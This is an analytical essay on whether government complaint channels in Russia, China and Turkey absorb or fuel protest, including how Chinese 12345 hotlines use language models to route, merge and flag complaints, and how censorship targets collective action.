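The Regional Governance Centers, which the authorities set up across Russia from 2020, collect complaints from social media as well as from official websites and route them to the agencies responsible. Someone who complains about a cold school on a local page may get an official reply underneath without filing anything. The propaganda department in J. Prefecture also searched for angry posts, but to inform officials, whereas the Russian centres are supposed to get a reply to the person who posted. Because the complaint begins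 in public, neighbours can see it and add their own, and the state has to respond in front of them or try to move the conversation elsewhere.

Moscow's Our City website, which opened in 2011, handles a narrower kind of complaint. A resident picks a problem from a fixed list, marks the place on a map and uploads a photograph, and the city publishes its response. Potholes suit this design well because one agency is responsible for the road, a photograph can show whether workers have filled the hole, and no official has to give up any power. Residents get redress when the city repairs their street. But the list covers the upkeep of things such as roads, courtyards and buildings, so a resident who objects to the route of a new road, or to the mayor who approved it, has to complain elsewhere.

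## Do official complaint channels reduce protest?

A Moscow resident who complains to the city and gets a courtyard repaired might never have protested anyway. People who say complaint channels prevent unrest often conflate three claims: that people complain instead of protesting, that the channel raises satisfaction with the government or trust in it, and that it helps the regime stay in power.

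Any of these can be true without the others. A worker may phone a hotline instead of striking and still end up trusting the government less. A popular hotline also won't protect a ruler from a coup by his generals.

The claims also need different evidence. To show that complaints replace protest, researchers would have to estimate how much the same people, with the same grievances and police, would have protested without the channel. They could do this if a government opened the channel in some towns before others, for reasons unrelated to unrest. To test the effect on trust, they can run an experiment in which only some people see the channel or get a reply. This works only if respondents feel safe giving honest answers. The claim about staying in power is the hardest to test, because there are few regimes to compare and each has many other ways of keeping power.

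### Complaining instead of protesting

Some of the most direct recent evidence on whether complaints replace protest comes from Russia. In *Quiet Resistance?*, Zinnatullin (2025) analysed 607,516 messages on VK, a Russian social network where people can complain to the Regional Governance Centers. Regions with more protest before the full-scale war in Ukraine used this system more, even after Zinnatullin controlled for each region's economy, internet access and the strength of its political machine. Zinnatullin concludes that Russians who can no longer protest have turned to legal and semi-formal outlets, and that the lack of protest is not a sign of apathy.

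The finding is better evidence that dissent moved into complaints than that the complaint system reduced protest. The state had also dismantled organisations that brought people together, including the regional campaign offices of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Suppose one region used to have 100 demonstrations a year and another had 10, and the police stopped them all. The first region probably still has more angry people, so it sends in more complaints. The figures would then look like Zinnatullin's, even though the complaint system had not prevented any demonstrations. The real complaint system might have prevented some by giving angry people something else to do, but comparing regions cannot separate these explanations.

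It is also hard to tell whether complaint channels reduce protest in China. Fu and Distelhorst distinguish contentious participation (disruptive methods such as protests and strikes) from institutionalised participation (approved channels such as hotlines, courts and official mailboxes). Opportunities for contentious participation narrowed sharply when Xi Jinping succeeded Hu Jintao, while the approved channels stayed open. People who switched from protests to a hotline could therefore have done so because they feared the police, because the hotline appealed to them, or both.

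Chih-Jou Jay Chen, in *A Protest Society Evaluated*, emphasizes policing more. Chen collected more than 12,000 news stories about mass protests in China between 2000 and 2019 and found that protest subsided after the mid-2010s. Chen argues that the regime under Xi relied increasingly on surveillance and repression to stop protests, and that it was less able than democracies to channel them into institutions. Part of the apparent decline may be due to reduced reporting, since the database depends on what journalists could publish.

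The political scientist Danielle Lussier gives complaints a larger role in Russia. In a policy memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, Lussier divides political participation by its effect on those in power. Elite-constraining participation, such as campaigning for opposition candidates, building parties and protesting, can stop leaders from exceeding their authority or making unpopular decisions. Elite-enabling participation, such as working for the ruling party's machine or taking a complaint to an official, helps leaders extend their authority. It builds loyalty among people who may accept leaders taking more power in return for benefits.

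Lussier cites polls by Russia's Levada Center. In April 2020, 13 per cent of respondents said they had made an appeal or complaint to a state office in the past year, and 3 per cent had joined a protest, march or strike. A year earlier, 49 per cent said they were prepared to appeal to the executive branch and 22 per cent to protest in the street. In Lussier's interviews, Russians tended to choose the methods they thought would work, and many regarded contacting an official as a private matter rather than as politics.

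These figures show that complaining is much more common than protesting, but not that it replaces protest. Many complaints are about things nobody would march over. The published percentages also do not show whether people who were prepared to protest but did not had complained instead. People's views of what works depend partly on what happens to protesters, so a preference for complaints may itself result from repression.

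Researchers disagree about whether petitioning is a form of protest. Lussier treats willingness to sign a petition as elite-enabling, while Fu and Distelhorst list petitioning among the contentious methods. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Picking your battles* (2025), an analysis of protest in Russia's regions during the war, counts petitions and meetings with the authorities as protest, along with strikes and hunger strikes. Under that definition, some Russians who seem to have given up protest for petitions are still protesting.

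Novaya Gazeta Europe studied protests using VK and posts from 2,572 Telegram news channels between 2022 and March 2025. Parties and other movements organised only 15 per cent of the protests, and local people organised most of the rest. Many protests on non-political matters succeeded. So despite repression and the complaint system, people still had some means of organising and some reasons to do so.

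### Good answers can encourage protest

Some scholars expect responsive government to produce more protest. Zheng and Meng (2021) link better responsiveness in China to a greater readiness to protest. In *E-Government Tools, Authoritarian Propaganda and Regime Support*, Sinanoglu and von Schiller (2025) summarise the argument that people who take part in responsive institutions may come to expect less repression, which makes them more willing to try other methods, including protest. A polite answer to a complaint also gives the complainant some evidence that speaking up is safe, which in Granovetter's terms lowers their threshold for joining a crowd.

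Any test of this idea has to account for reverse causation. County officials were more likely to reply to Chen and colleagues when a message hinted at collective action, so places with a lot of protest may have responsive officials because the officials are worried. A simple comparison of places would then find more protest where officials are more responsive, even if good answers never encouraged anyone to protest.

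Li Shao's *The Power of Protest Messages* examines how people in China decide whether to join a protest. Propaganda outlets there selectively emphasise the government's response when they report on protests, and Shao found that this made their news mobilise readers more than other outlets' news did. Readers who trusted the government paid more attention to its actions, while distrustful readers were more susceptible to the protesters' actions. Coverage meant to show that the government cares can evidently also lead readers to conclude that protesting works.

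The failures of official participation channels can also help organisers. In research by Greg Distelhorst, cited by Sinanoglu and von Schiller, activists in China used such failures to extract concessions. When the media reported the failures, activists could describe them as empty promises, an accusation they could not have made against a government that had never offered to listen.

Jonathan Hassid's *Safety Valve or Pressure Cooker?* (2012), which combines a large-scale content analysis of Chinese blogs with case studies, suggests that the same medium can calm people on one issue and stir them up on another. Blogs acted as a safety valve on issues where the mainstream media set the agenda, and as a pressure cooker where bloggers got ahead of journalists. This may be because the authorities have a chance to frame a story before bloggers take it up from the official press, but when bloggers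 break the story, the public is already discussing it by the time officials respond.

Hassid studied blogs rather than complaint offices, and did so before the tighter controls of the Xi years, but the distinction also applies to complaints. Once a grievance is public, a complaint form comes too late to keep people from finding one another.

### Do people trust the government more?

The evidence on attitudes is stronger because researchers have run experiments. In *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), Rory Truex randomly chose some Chinese internet users to see new online participation portals run by the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Less educated, politically excluded users who saw the portals were more satisfied with the regime and thought the government more responsive. The portals did not have this effect on better-educated or better-connected users,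 some of whom might be well placed to organise others.

Sinanoglu and von Schiller ran a larger test in Turkey between December 2024 and January 2025. Turks can send complaints, requests and messages to the president's office through an online portal called CIMER. By official count, it received more than six million petitions in 2022. The government heavily publicises the portal's successes, including a case in which officials persuaded two families to let a couple marry.

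The researchers randomly assigned about 4,600 people to four groups. A control group read a plain description of CIMER, the president's portal. The other groups also read messages based on ones the government had published: complaints that CIMER had resolved, affectionate notes to President Erdoğan, or thanks for bridges, drones and ambulances. In one of the resolved complaints, neighbours had sent the municipality a petition about drug dealing and looting. It had no effect for four and a half months, but after an appeal to CIMER the police sent more narcotics patrols.

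Reading messages about resolved complaints raised the odds of expressing more trust in the health ministry by 31 per cent. If half of a group initially trusted the ministry, that increase would bring the share to about 57 per cent. Among opposition voters, the odds of expressing more trust rose by between 36 and 47 per cent for the health ministry, the election council and government institutions overall. Opposition voters who had read the messages also gave CIMER about 1,700 lira more when asked to divide an imaginary 40,000 lira (roughly 1,000 dollars).

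Erdoğan gained much less. Among supporters of the governing alliance, all three kinds of message made him seem less popular, by 3.5 to 5.3 per cent. Sinanoglu and von Schiller suggest that supporters may have tired of constant propaganda, and that stories of solved problems show how many problems there are. Turkish nationalists, who vote for both government and opposition parties, became more favourable to strongman rule, but two of the three messages also made them more afraid of repression.

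This is good evidence that publicity about a complaint portal can raise trust in institutions, at least for the length of a survey, but weaker evidence about the effects of complaining. Nobody in the experiment filed a complaint or received a reply, the money was imaginary, and the main outcomes did not include willingness to protest. The researchers also examined many outcomes in several subgroups, so some of the smaller results may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues sent test complaints in China, but the researchers could not do the same here because CIMER requires a national identity number and encouraging people to use it might have put them at risk.

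The Turkish experiment used official success stories. *Authoritarian responsiveness and political attitudes during COVID-19* (Wei, Yao and Zhang, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which Chinese respondents instead read real requests for medical help, which the government had let people post publicly on Weibo during the pandemic. Reading the requests did not improve respondents' ratings of the government's effectiveness and sometimes lowered them. Among more than 10,000 related Weibo posts, critical ones far outnumbered those that praised the government. Wei, Yao and Zhang conclude that the requests drew attention to problems and failures that readers might otherwise have missed.

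The two experiments differ in country and subject, so the contrast proves little by itself. Still, it fits the way officials in F District chose which complaints to publish. Showing onlookers a selection of solved cases can win their support for a channel, but the channel can lose that support if they see all the complaints, including unsolved ones.

The best evidence on people who do get a reply concerns whether they keep reporting. *Escaping the disengagement dilemma*, by Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs, describes field experiments in Uganda in which citizens reported on public services such as waste collection. Government responses increased reporting over several months, but only among the people recruited earliest, who had been reporting the longest. People who keep reporting uncollected rubbish presumably see some point in it, but the experiments do not show whether they are any less likely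 to join a demonstration about it.

### Does a cheap action use up the will to act?

Complaining online takes little effort, as does signing a petition or sharing a post. Critics call such signing and sharing slacktivism, and suspect that people who do these things feel they have done enough. Others think a small action is a first step towards a larger one.

Schumann and Klein (2015), in *Substitute or stepping stone?*, tested both ideas in three experiments with groups of 76, 59 and 48 people, using the environment as the shared cause. Low-effort online actions made participants less willing to join a panel discussion or a demonstration, and less likely to sign a petition. Schumann and Klein found that this was because participants felt they had already made a substantial contribution to the group's success, not because of vanity, as the critics had claimed. All three samples were small,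 and it is easier to say one would join a demonstration than to join it.

Other researchers have found the opposite or no effect. Lee and Hsieh (2013), in *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, report that people who signed an online petition were more likely to give money to a related charity. Schumann and Klein note that signing did not affect people's willingness to demonstrate in that study. They also cite a study by Vissers and Stolle in which people who joined a political party's Facebook group were more likely to attend protests afterwards.

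In *All click, no action?* (2019), Wilkins, Livingstone and Levine studied who goes on to further activism after sharing a campaign online. They gave 143 people, mostly young and many of them students, a chance to share an article from an invented campaign against domestic violence towards migrant women. To encourage honest answers, they attached sensors that participants did not know were switched off. After each person had decided whether to share, the researchers told them that social media support would have either a large or a small impact on the campaign. A week later, they asked participants about their activism for other causes. Sharing the article went with more activism afterwards only among people who were already active and had been told that their action was effective.

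That result is tentative because participants chose whether to share. Only 36 did, and 17 of those were told that sharing had a large impact. The standard for "already active" was also modest, since the average participant spent less than six minutes a week on online campaigning.

These studies concern people acting for a shared cause, so they are limited evidence about complaint offices. Someone who reports a leak in their own roof has not contributed to any group, so they probably would not feel that they had done their part for one. People who sign a petition on a website that displays thousands of signatures could feel this. Seeing how many others have signed may also help them organise, so the website could satisfy some signatories and encourage others.

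### Staying in power

A complaint channel could help a regime last even if it has no effect on protest. In Lussier's account of Russia, the president's office uses appeals to check how regional and local governments are performing, and then sends help or replaces officials. This makes it harder for governors and mayors to act independently and build a following that could rival the Kremlin's. The president received between about 700,000 and 1.1 million appeals a year in the decade Lussier examined. Przeworski noted that few authoritarian breakdowns result from mass protest, so controlling subordinates may matter at least as much to a regime's survival as preventing protest.

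Lussier makes a plausible case that appeals stabilise the regime, based on how the system works and how many people use it, but the memo offers no comparison with a similar regime that lacked such a system. Baogang He and Mark Warren, who study public deliberation in China, leave open whether controlled consultation will strengthen authoritarian rule in the long term or be an early step towards democracy.

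A critic in the French online magazine La Vie des idées (2026) objects that nearly all research on Chinese consultation focuses on whether it is democracy or mere staging, and so misses more important answers. The essay cites Truex's finding that consultation by China's legislature measurably affected policy. Better policy might keep a regime in power by giving people less to complain about, which would be redressing grievances rather than absorbing dissent.

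### When channels calm and when they mobilise

Complaint channels seem most likely to calm people when the office that receives the complaint can fix the problem and does so. A reply alone is less reliable, including in democracies. *Tweeting for the Cause* (2021) cites interviews about Britain's first government petition website, in which petitioners who had received official replies were commonly unhappy with them. Often the government had just repeated what it had said before.

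A polite reply to a complaint can make protest look safer only if the authorities tolerate protest about as much as they tolerate complaints. In the Russian town of Frolovo, an elderly resident named Malinovsky took several written complaints about a polluting plant to city hall in person. According to Meduza's *I'm tired of living in hell* (2025), the mayor reported him for organising an "unauthorized protest" over the filming of a video appeal to Vladimir Putin. Neighbours who heard about this might well stop complaining, even if they were no more satisfied.

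Channels are more likely to mobilise people when organised groups can use them. The Wilson Center's *Listening and Learning* describes how this works in China, where officials normally keep policymakers away from advocates. When the government invites public comment on a draft law, civil society organisations can legitimately put their views to the people writing it and use the consultation to mobilise support, opportunities that an individual with a housing complaint doesn't have.

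A channel may also lose its calming effect when people see it as their last chance. Most Russians regard a complaint to the president as a last resort, according to CEPA's *Russian discontent bubbles beneath the surface*. If that fails, there is no higher office to try, and some people have begun to appeal in public. In 2026 the blogger Victoria Bonya addressed Putin in a 19-minute video criticising the government, one of several such appeals covered in The Pioneer's *Another wave of public outcry tests Putin’s rule in wartime Russia*. Analysts saw no imminent threat to Putin in these appeals, but Bonya's video reached a far larger audience than a letter to the president's reception office would have, with 31 million views on Instagram.

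## What changes when AI handles the complaints?

In almost every sizeable Chinese city, people can complain to the government by dialling 12345. The hotline grew out of the mayor's lines that Shenyang and Wuhan opened in 1983, and some callers still interrupt the operator to ask for the mayor. The operators have very little authority. China News Weekly's *Last two months and you count as an old hand* (2026) cites a report on 172 cities, 83 per cent of which hire contractors to run the hotline. Even operators on the government payroll usually have to pass complaints to the department responsible. Some people ring more than a hundred times a day just to swear at the operators, often because a problem they reported long ago is still unsolved and the hotline can do nothing more about it.

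The hotlines are also getting busier. Jiangsu, a province of 85 million people, received 11.1 million requests in 2017 and 44.4 million in 2025, according to CCTV.com's *12345, the change after the call* (2026). Beijing's hotline received 7 million in 2019 and 25.8 million in 2025, an official told the state television programme transcribed in Hangzhou.com.cn's *News 1+1* (2026).

Cities began adding large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had deployed DeepSeek for some purpose, according to a think tank cited in China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. In Guiyang, one of the first uses was the 12345 hotline.

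Most early hotline AI systems could not file a complaint. *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability*, by Soon Kueh, describes a university survey of 36 major cities, 14 of which had an AI service on the hotline's website. All 14 services could answer questions, but only five could file a complaint. Twenty-eight of the cities had a hotline app. Nine of those apps included AI, and three of the nine could file a complaint.

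Newer counts instead measure the tools that operators and dispatchers use. Pan Liang (2026) reports in *Guarding people's livelihoods with digital warmth* that by July 2026, hotlines in 20 Guangdong cities were using AI to assist operators, sort complaints or merge duplicates. The Tsinghua University scholar Zhang Xiaojin said in an interview with Zheng Xinyu (2026) that many cities had automatic dispatch, automated follow-up calls and software that detects callers' emotions, while others still used only voice menus and typed up tickets.

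### From the call to the ticket

For *Inside Beijing's 12345 hotline hall* (2026), a Legal Daily reporter listened in as a resident called to complain about noise from a building site. While the operator calmed the caller and typed, software looked up the relevant guidance and a list of points to ask about, then summarised the complaint and suggested which office should handle it. When the call ended, the system produced a standard ticket and sent it to the local subdistrict.

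Beijing's app can take a complaint without an operator. In a demonstration described in Beijing Daily's *One hotline sets a new pace for city governance* (2026), a staff member reported that nobody had collected the rubbish downstairs. The AI agent asked what the address was, how long the rubbish had been there and whether the resident had contacted the property manager, but not whether the neighbours had the same problem. It accepted photographs, asked the user to confirm the spot on a map and filed the ticket.

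Shenzhen's dispatchers used to choose the department for each complaint by hand, sorting complaints into more than 4,000 categories. New staff took a long time to train and often chose the wrong category. An AI model now compares a complaint's wording with the categories and picks one in seconds. It also searches a database of policies and past answers to draft a reply for the operator.

Shanghai 12345 hotline's *Procurement Requirements*, a tender for data analysis and AI services, shows how quickly a large hotline can expand these tools. Four operator desks had automatic ticket writing in 2024, and 80 were due to have it in 2025. For 2026, the hotline ordered AI tools for 400 desks. It also ordered a function that automatically archives messages classed as invalid or abusive. This would spare staff much distress, but people who swear at a hotline often have an old, unsolved complaint, and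 it may go unread if software archives the message.

### What officials have measured

Officials and state media report large gains. The figures for Liaoning and Guangzhou come from Ma's *City officials looking for DeepSeek help* (2025) and China Daily's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (2025). Soon Kueh gives those for Kunshan. The most recent figures, for the small western city of Jiayuguan, are from Yu Xiaoming's *Jiayuguan's 12345 hotline platform raises its level of smart service* (2026).

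| Place | What officials measured | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Liaoning | Correct lead department chosen when a complaint involves several | From about 85% to over 95% |
| Guangzhou | Average wait for an answer | Down 43% |
| Guangzhou | Calls directed correctly | 97% |
| Kunshan | Time to process a ticket | Down 30% |
| Kunshan | Policy questions answered directly and correctly | Up 10% |
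| Jiayuguan | Average time to handle a ticket | From 8 minutes to 3 |

These figures all concern speed, answers to questions or routing, and none measures redress. A shorter wait is welcome, but it saves little time compared with how long a complaint spends with the department. Liaoning's head of technology also said that dispatching a ticket now takes seconds instead of ten minutes. In F District, where officials had seven days to reply, ten minutes would be about a thousandth of the time allowed.

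Better routing helps more. If Liaoning's figures are right, about 100 more of every 1,000 complaints involving several departments reach the right one on the first attempt. When a complaint goes to the wrong department, that department has to send it back, and the complainant waits while offices argue about whose job it is. But better routing doesn't give a department the money or authority it may need to solve the problem.

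Nanjing addressed that weakness by putting people with authority in the call centre. The city's hotline receives more than 17,000 requests a month that are police matters, so in July 2025 the police posted ten staff there. Requests for help that used to have a deadline of five working days now usually take about ten minutes, a police official told CCTV.com, and the ten staff settle 40 per cent of requests themselves. These figures are also official, but they include cases actually closed.

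The resolution rates that some hotlines report are hard to interpret. Beijing's resolution and satisfaction rates have both stayed above 97 per cent, far higher than anything researchers found in F District. Hotlines can leave some tickets out of such scores. China News Weekly found that in one northern city, an office that considers a request unreasonable can apply to exclude it, using a list of 620 permitted grounds and evidence from the recorded call. One ground is that the caller insulted the staff, and an operator said she now hopes people will swear at her. Zhang Xiaojin sees a contradiction between high satisfaction scores and the falling share of tickets that hotlines handle directly. Zhang supports using AI but says algorithms cannot solve complex conflicts or problems left over from the past.

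Officials can also use drones to check whether a reported problem has been fixed. In Zhuhai, a drone photographs the problem, then photographs it again after the department has closed the case, and officials compare the images. Pan says this prevents false reports of success. The system covers 76 kinds of problem visible from the air, such as illegal building and parking, but it would not help with complaints about unpaid wages.

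### What the national rules allow

In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the country's main planning agency published national rules for AI in government, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. They list 13 uses that departments may try. One is task assignment, in which a model identifies, sorts and ranks incoming calls, documents and work orders by priority. Another is policy assessment, in which a model analyses public feedback and satisfaction to assess whether a policy is working.

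Under the guidelines, departments may use models to predict natural disasters and market trouble. In emergencies and other "sudden incidents", they may also use them to analyse public reactions and look for potential risks. The term "sudden incidents" is broad enough to include a protest, although the guidelines do not mention protests.

Under the guidelines, models should play only a "supportive" role, and departments should label AI output and warn users of the models' limitations. The guidelines do not require departments to tell complainants how a model ranked or grouped their complaint. County governments should also, in principle, use the models and computing power of the level above them instead of building their own. This might make it harder for local officials to hide complaints, as the propaganda department in J Prefecture did, if the higher level could also see the data, but sharing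 a model does not guarantee that access.

In June 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025), which serves China's cabinet, told local governments to use AI on the hotlines to answer questions, fill in tickets, make follow-up calls and analyse complaints. It said they should normally merge repeated complaints into one ticket. It also told them to give the police leads about people who maliciously disrupt the hotline.

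### Fixing problems before anyone complains

The same document tells officials to tackle common problems at the source, before anyone complains. Two sentences later, it tells them to give early warning of demands that are "risky" or show the first signs of trouble, and to stop these from spreading or escalating. The two jobs are quite different, but officials can use the same hotline data for both.

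The first job can be very good service. *Building a New Closed-Loop Ecosystem for Smart Governance* (2026) describes a resident of Shimen county in Hunan who reported during the Spring Festival that the gas pressure at home was too low to cook or keep warm. Engineers traced the fault to a pressure regulator that served about 200 households and repaired it by the next morning. The hotline then checked citywide gas data from the holiday period for similar problems.

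Beijing does this on a larger scale. Under a scheme called "one issue a month", staff pick out frequent complaints and study their causes. The scheme has covered more than 70 problems and led to more than 500 policy measures, according to Beijing Daily. Such a scheme can help people who never complained, though the number of measures doesn't show how well they worked.

The second job has an older history. Soon Kueh traces the slogan about fixing things before a complaint to the "Fengqiao Experience", a model of local government from Zhejiang in the early 1960s that Xi Jinping has revived. One of its principles is to settle conflicts on the spot without passing them to higher officials. A local official can follow this principle by solving a problem or by keeping higher officials from hearing about it.

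Shenzhen now looks for complaints online without waiting for people to contact the hotline. Pan reports that its system monitors 461 accounts and 42 online platforms for 1,152 keywords, and opens a case when it finds a new problem with a precise address and a picture. This is convenient for problems like potholes, but it also allows officials to reach someone who posts about a dispute with the government before many other people have responded. That would remove much of the advantage that Buntaine and colleagues found in complaining publicly.

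A fall in complaints is therefore ambiguous. Li Rongwei, the head of the Party's social work department in Shaoyang, told China City News (*Digital intelligence improves hotlines*, 2026) that the city had used hotline data to find the streets and housing estates with the most conflicts and send help there. Complaints from those communities then fell sharply. Officials may have solved the problems, or residents may have decided that complaining was pointless or unwise. Only a check on the original problems could show which had happened.

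### Three hundred unfinished flats

Clustering sharpens the choice between these two jobs. A language model can turn each complaint into a long list of numbers, so that complaints with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then groups the complaints whose lists are closest, even if they share few words. For example, "my flat is two years late" and "the cranes have gone and the bank still wants its money" end up in the same group.

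Suppose 300 people have paid for flats in a project that the developer has abandoned, and each calls the hotline separately. Once software has identified them as a group, officials can do at least three things.

Officials can treat the 300 buyers' complaints as one failure. A single ticket goes to the housing authority with the developer's name and the number of buyers, and inspectors find out where the money went. Beijing's monthly scheme is an example of this approach, which gives the buyers a much better chance than if each explained their mortgage to a different clerk.

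Officials can also divide the group into 300 private disputes. AI drafts each buyer a courteous reply in seconds, with advice on suing the developer under their own contract. None of the buyers learns about the others, even though software has counted them all. The hotline closes 300 tickets, which raises its completion rate.

Officials can instead treat the buyers as a group likely to protest. The hotline already has their phone numbers and a record of who has called most often. The local authorities could visit the most persistent buyers before any of them have met each other, to offer help, warn them off, or both.

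Merging repeated complaints can expose a widespread grievance or hide it. In Shenzhen, AI has cut repeated complaints by 89 per cent, which saves local staff from answering the same complaint over and over. If a merged ticket records that 300 people complained, it is stronger evidence than any single call, but counting it as one complaint in the statistics makes the grievance look small.

Officials have documented several parts of this example. *Launch event held for results of 12345 hotline agent 2.0* (Jin Boyuan, 2026) describes a system in Dalian that merges similar complaints and looks for "clustered" and early-stage risks. Shanghai's tender covers quarterly analysis of frequent callers, daily warning reports, software to find complaints shared by many people, and an improved model for recognising callers' threats. A caller might threaten to petition in Beijing or to jump off a roof,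 and in the second case an early warning could save a life. The tender shows what the hotline wanted to buy, but not what staff do with the results.

The harmful versions are mostly inference. There is no published case of a hotline using AI to split up a group to keep its members from finding one another, or of police visiting people because a hotline's model had flagged them. China Brief found no evidence in early 2025 that officials were using DeepSeek for surveillance or repression. The inference is still reasonable, because F District's officials already handled collective disputes separately, and kept many out of public view, without language models.

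### Ten thousand false alarms

Some people fear that such systems will let rulers detect every protest before it starts. Simple arithmetic makes this unlikely. Suppose a hotline receives a million complaints and 100 of them really are precursors of protest. A model detects 90 per cent of the precursors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It raises 90 true alarms and 1% × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

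90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

so officials would have to investigate about 112 alarms to find one real precursor. At the same error rate, Beijing's 25.8 million requests would produce about 700 false alarms a day.

Officials can change the threshold (the risk score at which the model raises an alarm), but they cannot avoid the trade-off. The table compares the example with a looser and a stricter threshold, both with invented error rates.

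| Setting | Precursors detected | Precursors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (99% detected, 5% falsely flagged) | 99 | 1 | 49,995 |
| Middle (90%, 1%) | 90 | 10 | 9,999 |
| Strict (50%, 0.1%) | 50 | 50 | about 1,000 |

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A low threshold for identifying threats flags innocent people and creates new grievances, while a high one misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two, tightening control around sensitive moments and abruptly loosening it after a backlash. They think better AI will not end the dilemma, because real threats will remain rare, people will learn which words and habits attract attention, and local officials will keep adjusting the data to please their superiors.

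Their main example is China's pandemic health code, an app that restricted people's movements by showing green, yellow or red. The system wrongly confined some people to quarantine. Officials in Henan reportedly also turned bank depositors' codes red in 2022 to stop them from travelling to a protest, but that was deliberate abuse, not a model's mistake. When the government dropped its strict Covid policy that December, it had economic reasons as well as protests to consider. The episode is suggestive, but it is not a test of how officials would set the threshold on a complaint hotline.

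The arithmetic is also less reassuring than it looks, because staff can check the model's alarms. The model in the example has reduced a million complaints to about 10,000 and kept 90 of the 100 that matter. If staff then checked those 10,000 using independent information, with the same error rates as the model, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. The checks would not be fully independent, since a misleading complaint may fool both the model and the staff. But Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves accept that AI can help a state by sorting leads for people to review.

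Officials can also look for groups of complaints instead of individual ones. Three hundred calls about one building project are far more informative than one angry call. But the size of a group can also mislead officials. During a boy band's concerts in Xuzhou, fans made 48,000 calls to the hotline in an organised campaign over how the event was being run. A model built to detect sudden, coordinated anger would have flagged these calls, though the fans were not trying to change who governs China.

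The people who set the threshold will not bear all the consequences of its errors. Officials like those in F District, who can fail their assessment over a single collective incident, would probably choose a low threshold and tolerate a lot of false alarms.

The harm false alarms do depends on how officials respond to them. If officials detain people, 9,999 mistakes would be a disaster for those people and quite possibly for the government. If they make a friendly telephone call, few people will object to 9,999 unnecessary calls, so false alarms protect people much less against absorption than against repression. If they get wages paid, as they did for the migrant workers in F District, a false alarm means that someone who would never have protested gets paid too.

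## How can feeds and moderation permit criticism but hinder organising?

People who complain on social media can see one another, unlike people who phone a hotline, so a government that wants to hear complaints without helping the complainants organise has a harder job online. In 2011, China's censors handled this by removing most posts about certain events while leaving up a lot of harsh criticism. King, Pan and Roberts found this pattern by collecting posts before the censors got to them (*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, 2013).

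Censors at the time mostly read posts by hand, usually within 24 hours. The researchers' software worked faster, downloading posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 and then repeatedly checking whether they were still there. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game. The researchers rated each topic's sensitivity, but the ratings were a poor guide to what censors removed. Censors took down 24 per cent of posts on the topics rated most sensitive and 16 per cent on those rated least sensitive.

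The researchers also found 87 sudden surges in posting, traced each to an event, and compared the share of posts removed during the surge with the share removed at other times. When the event had collective-action potential, the share removed was 27 percentage points higher on average during the surge. It was 1 point lower during surges about government policy and 4 points lower during surges about other news.

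Collective-action potential is the degree to which a message could help people organise, whatever opinion it expresses. King and colleagues assessed events, because judging each message would have been much harder for them and for the censors. An event had this potential if it involved a protest or an organised crowd, concerned someone who had organised one before, or stirred up the kind of nationalism that had led to protests.

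Whether a post criticised or supported the state made no measurable difference to whether censors removed it. They removed about 80 per cent of both kinds of post about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing over housing demolition in Fuzhou, and about 10 per cent of both kinds about the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices. They left up a blogger's claim that officials in the city of Yulin all had mistresses, but removed a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation for demolished homes. They also removed a rumour that the iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had set off a rush to buy salt.

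Two subjects faced heavy censorship all the time. One was pornography, and the other was criticism of the censors.

The study could not capture posts that keyword filters had blocked in advance, or anything people were too frightened to write. King and colleagues thought these missing discussions probably mattered most to the government.

### How well has the finding lasted?

Officials may have asked for some of the criticism they tolerated. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the sampled posts coincided with official consultations inviting comments on proposed policies. Leaving those comments online does not show that a government would tolerate uninvited ones. Gueorguiev and Malesky recommend a more conservative version of the original claim.

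Later research has found that the opinion expressed also affects what is censored. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) cites two studies in which negative sentiment was the strongest predictor of censorship. *Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* (2023) used a leaked database from a website that republishes essays by Chinese intellectuals. The authorities had ordered the removal of 5,406 of its 144,280 articles. They tended to remove essays that contradicted basic national policies or official history, and writers who had insulted the Party's supreme leaders could have all their work removed from the site.

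That website is a special case, since its contributors write long essays under their own names. On social media, influence seems to count for more. *Service-Level Censorship*, by Batke and Edelson, cites research by Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller on how Chinese platforms decide which users to report to the authorities. The platforms paid more attention to who was posting and how widely a post was spreading than to its content.

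King and colleagues studied posts collected before Xi Jinping came to power. Their finding that censors concentrated on posts about collective events has held up better than their claim that criticism was no more likely to be censored, but neither can be assumed to describe Chinese censorship today. Censors may also benefit from removing harmless material. According to Poliscidata's summary, a study of 28 million censored articles argues that people get used to censorship and object to it less when it also covers non-political topics.

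### Friction, distraction and a chosen target

Deletion can backfire if people notice it. Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote the 2013 study, told The Monkey Cage (2018) that obvious censorship signals that the government has something to hide and can draw people towards the banned material. Roberts describes two quieter methods. Friction makes information slower or more awkward to reach, for example by rearranging search results. Flooding buries it under other posts. Both rely on most people being too impatient to look beyond what is easiest to find.

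Friction fails to keep people from content they badly want. Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes how, after China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users got around the country's internet controls for the first time to keep their entertainment, and soon moved on from pictures of pop stars to banned political sites. Downloads of the necessary software also jumped after the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin, when people were looking for news of the disaster.

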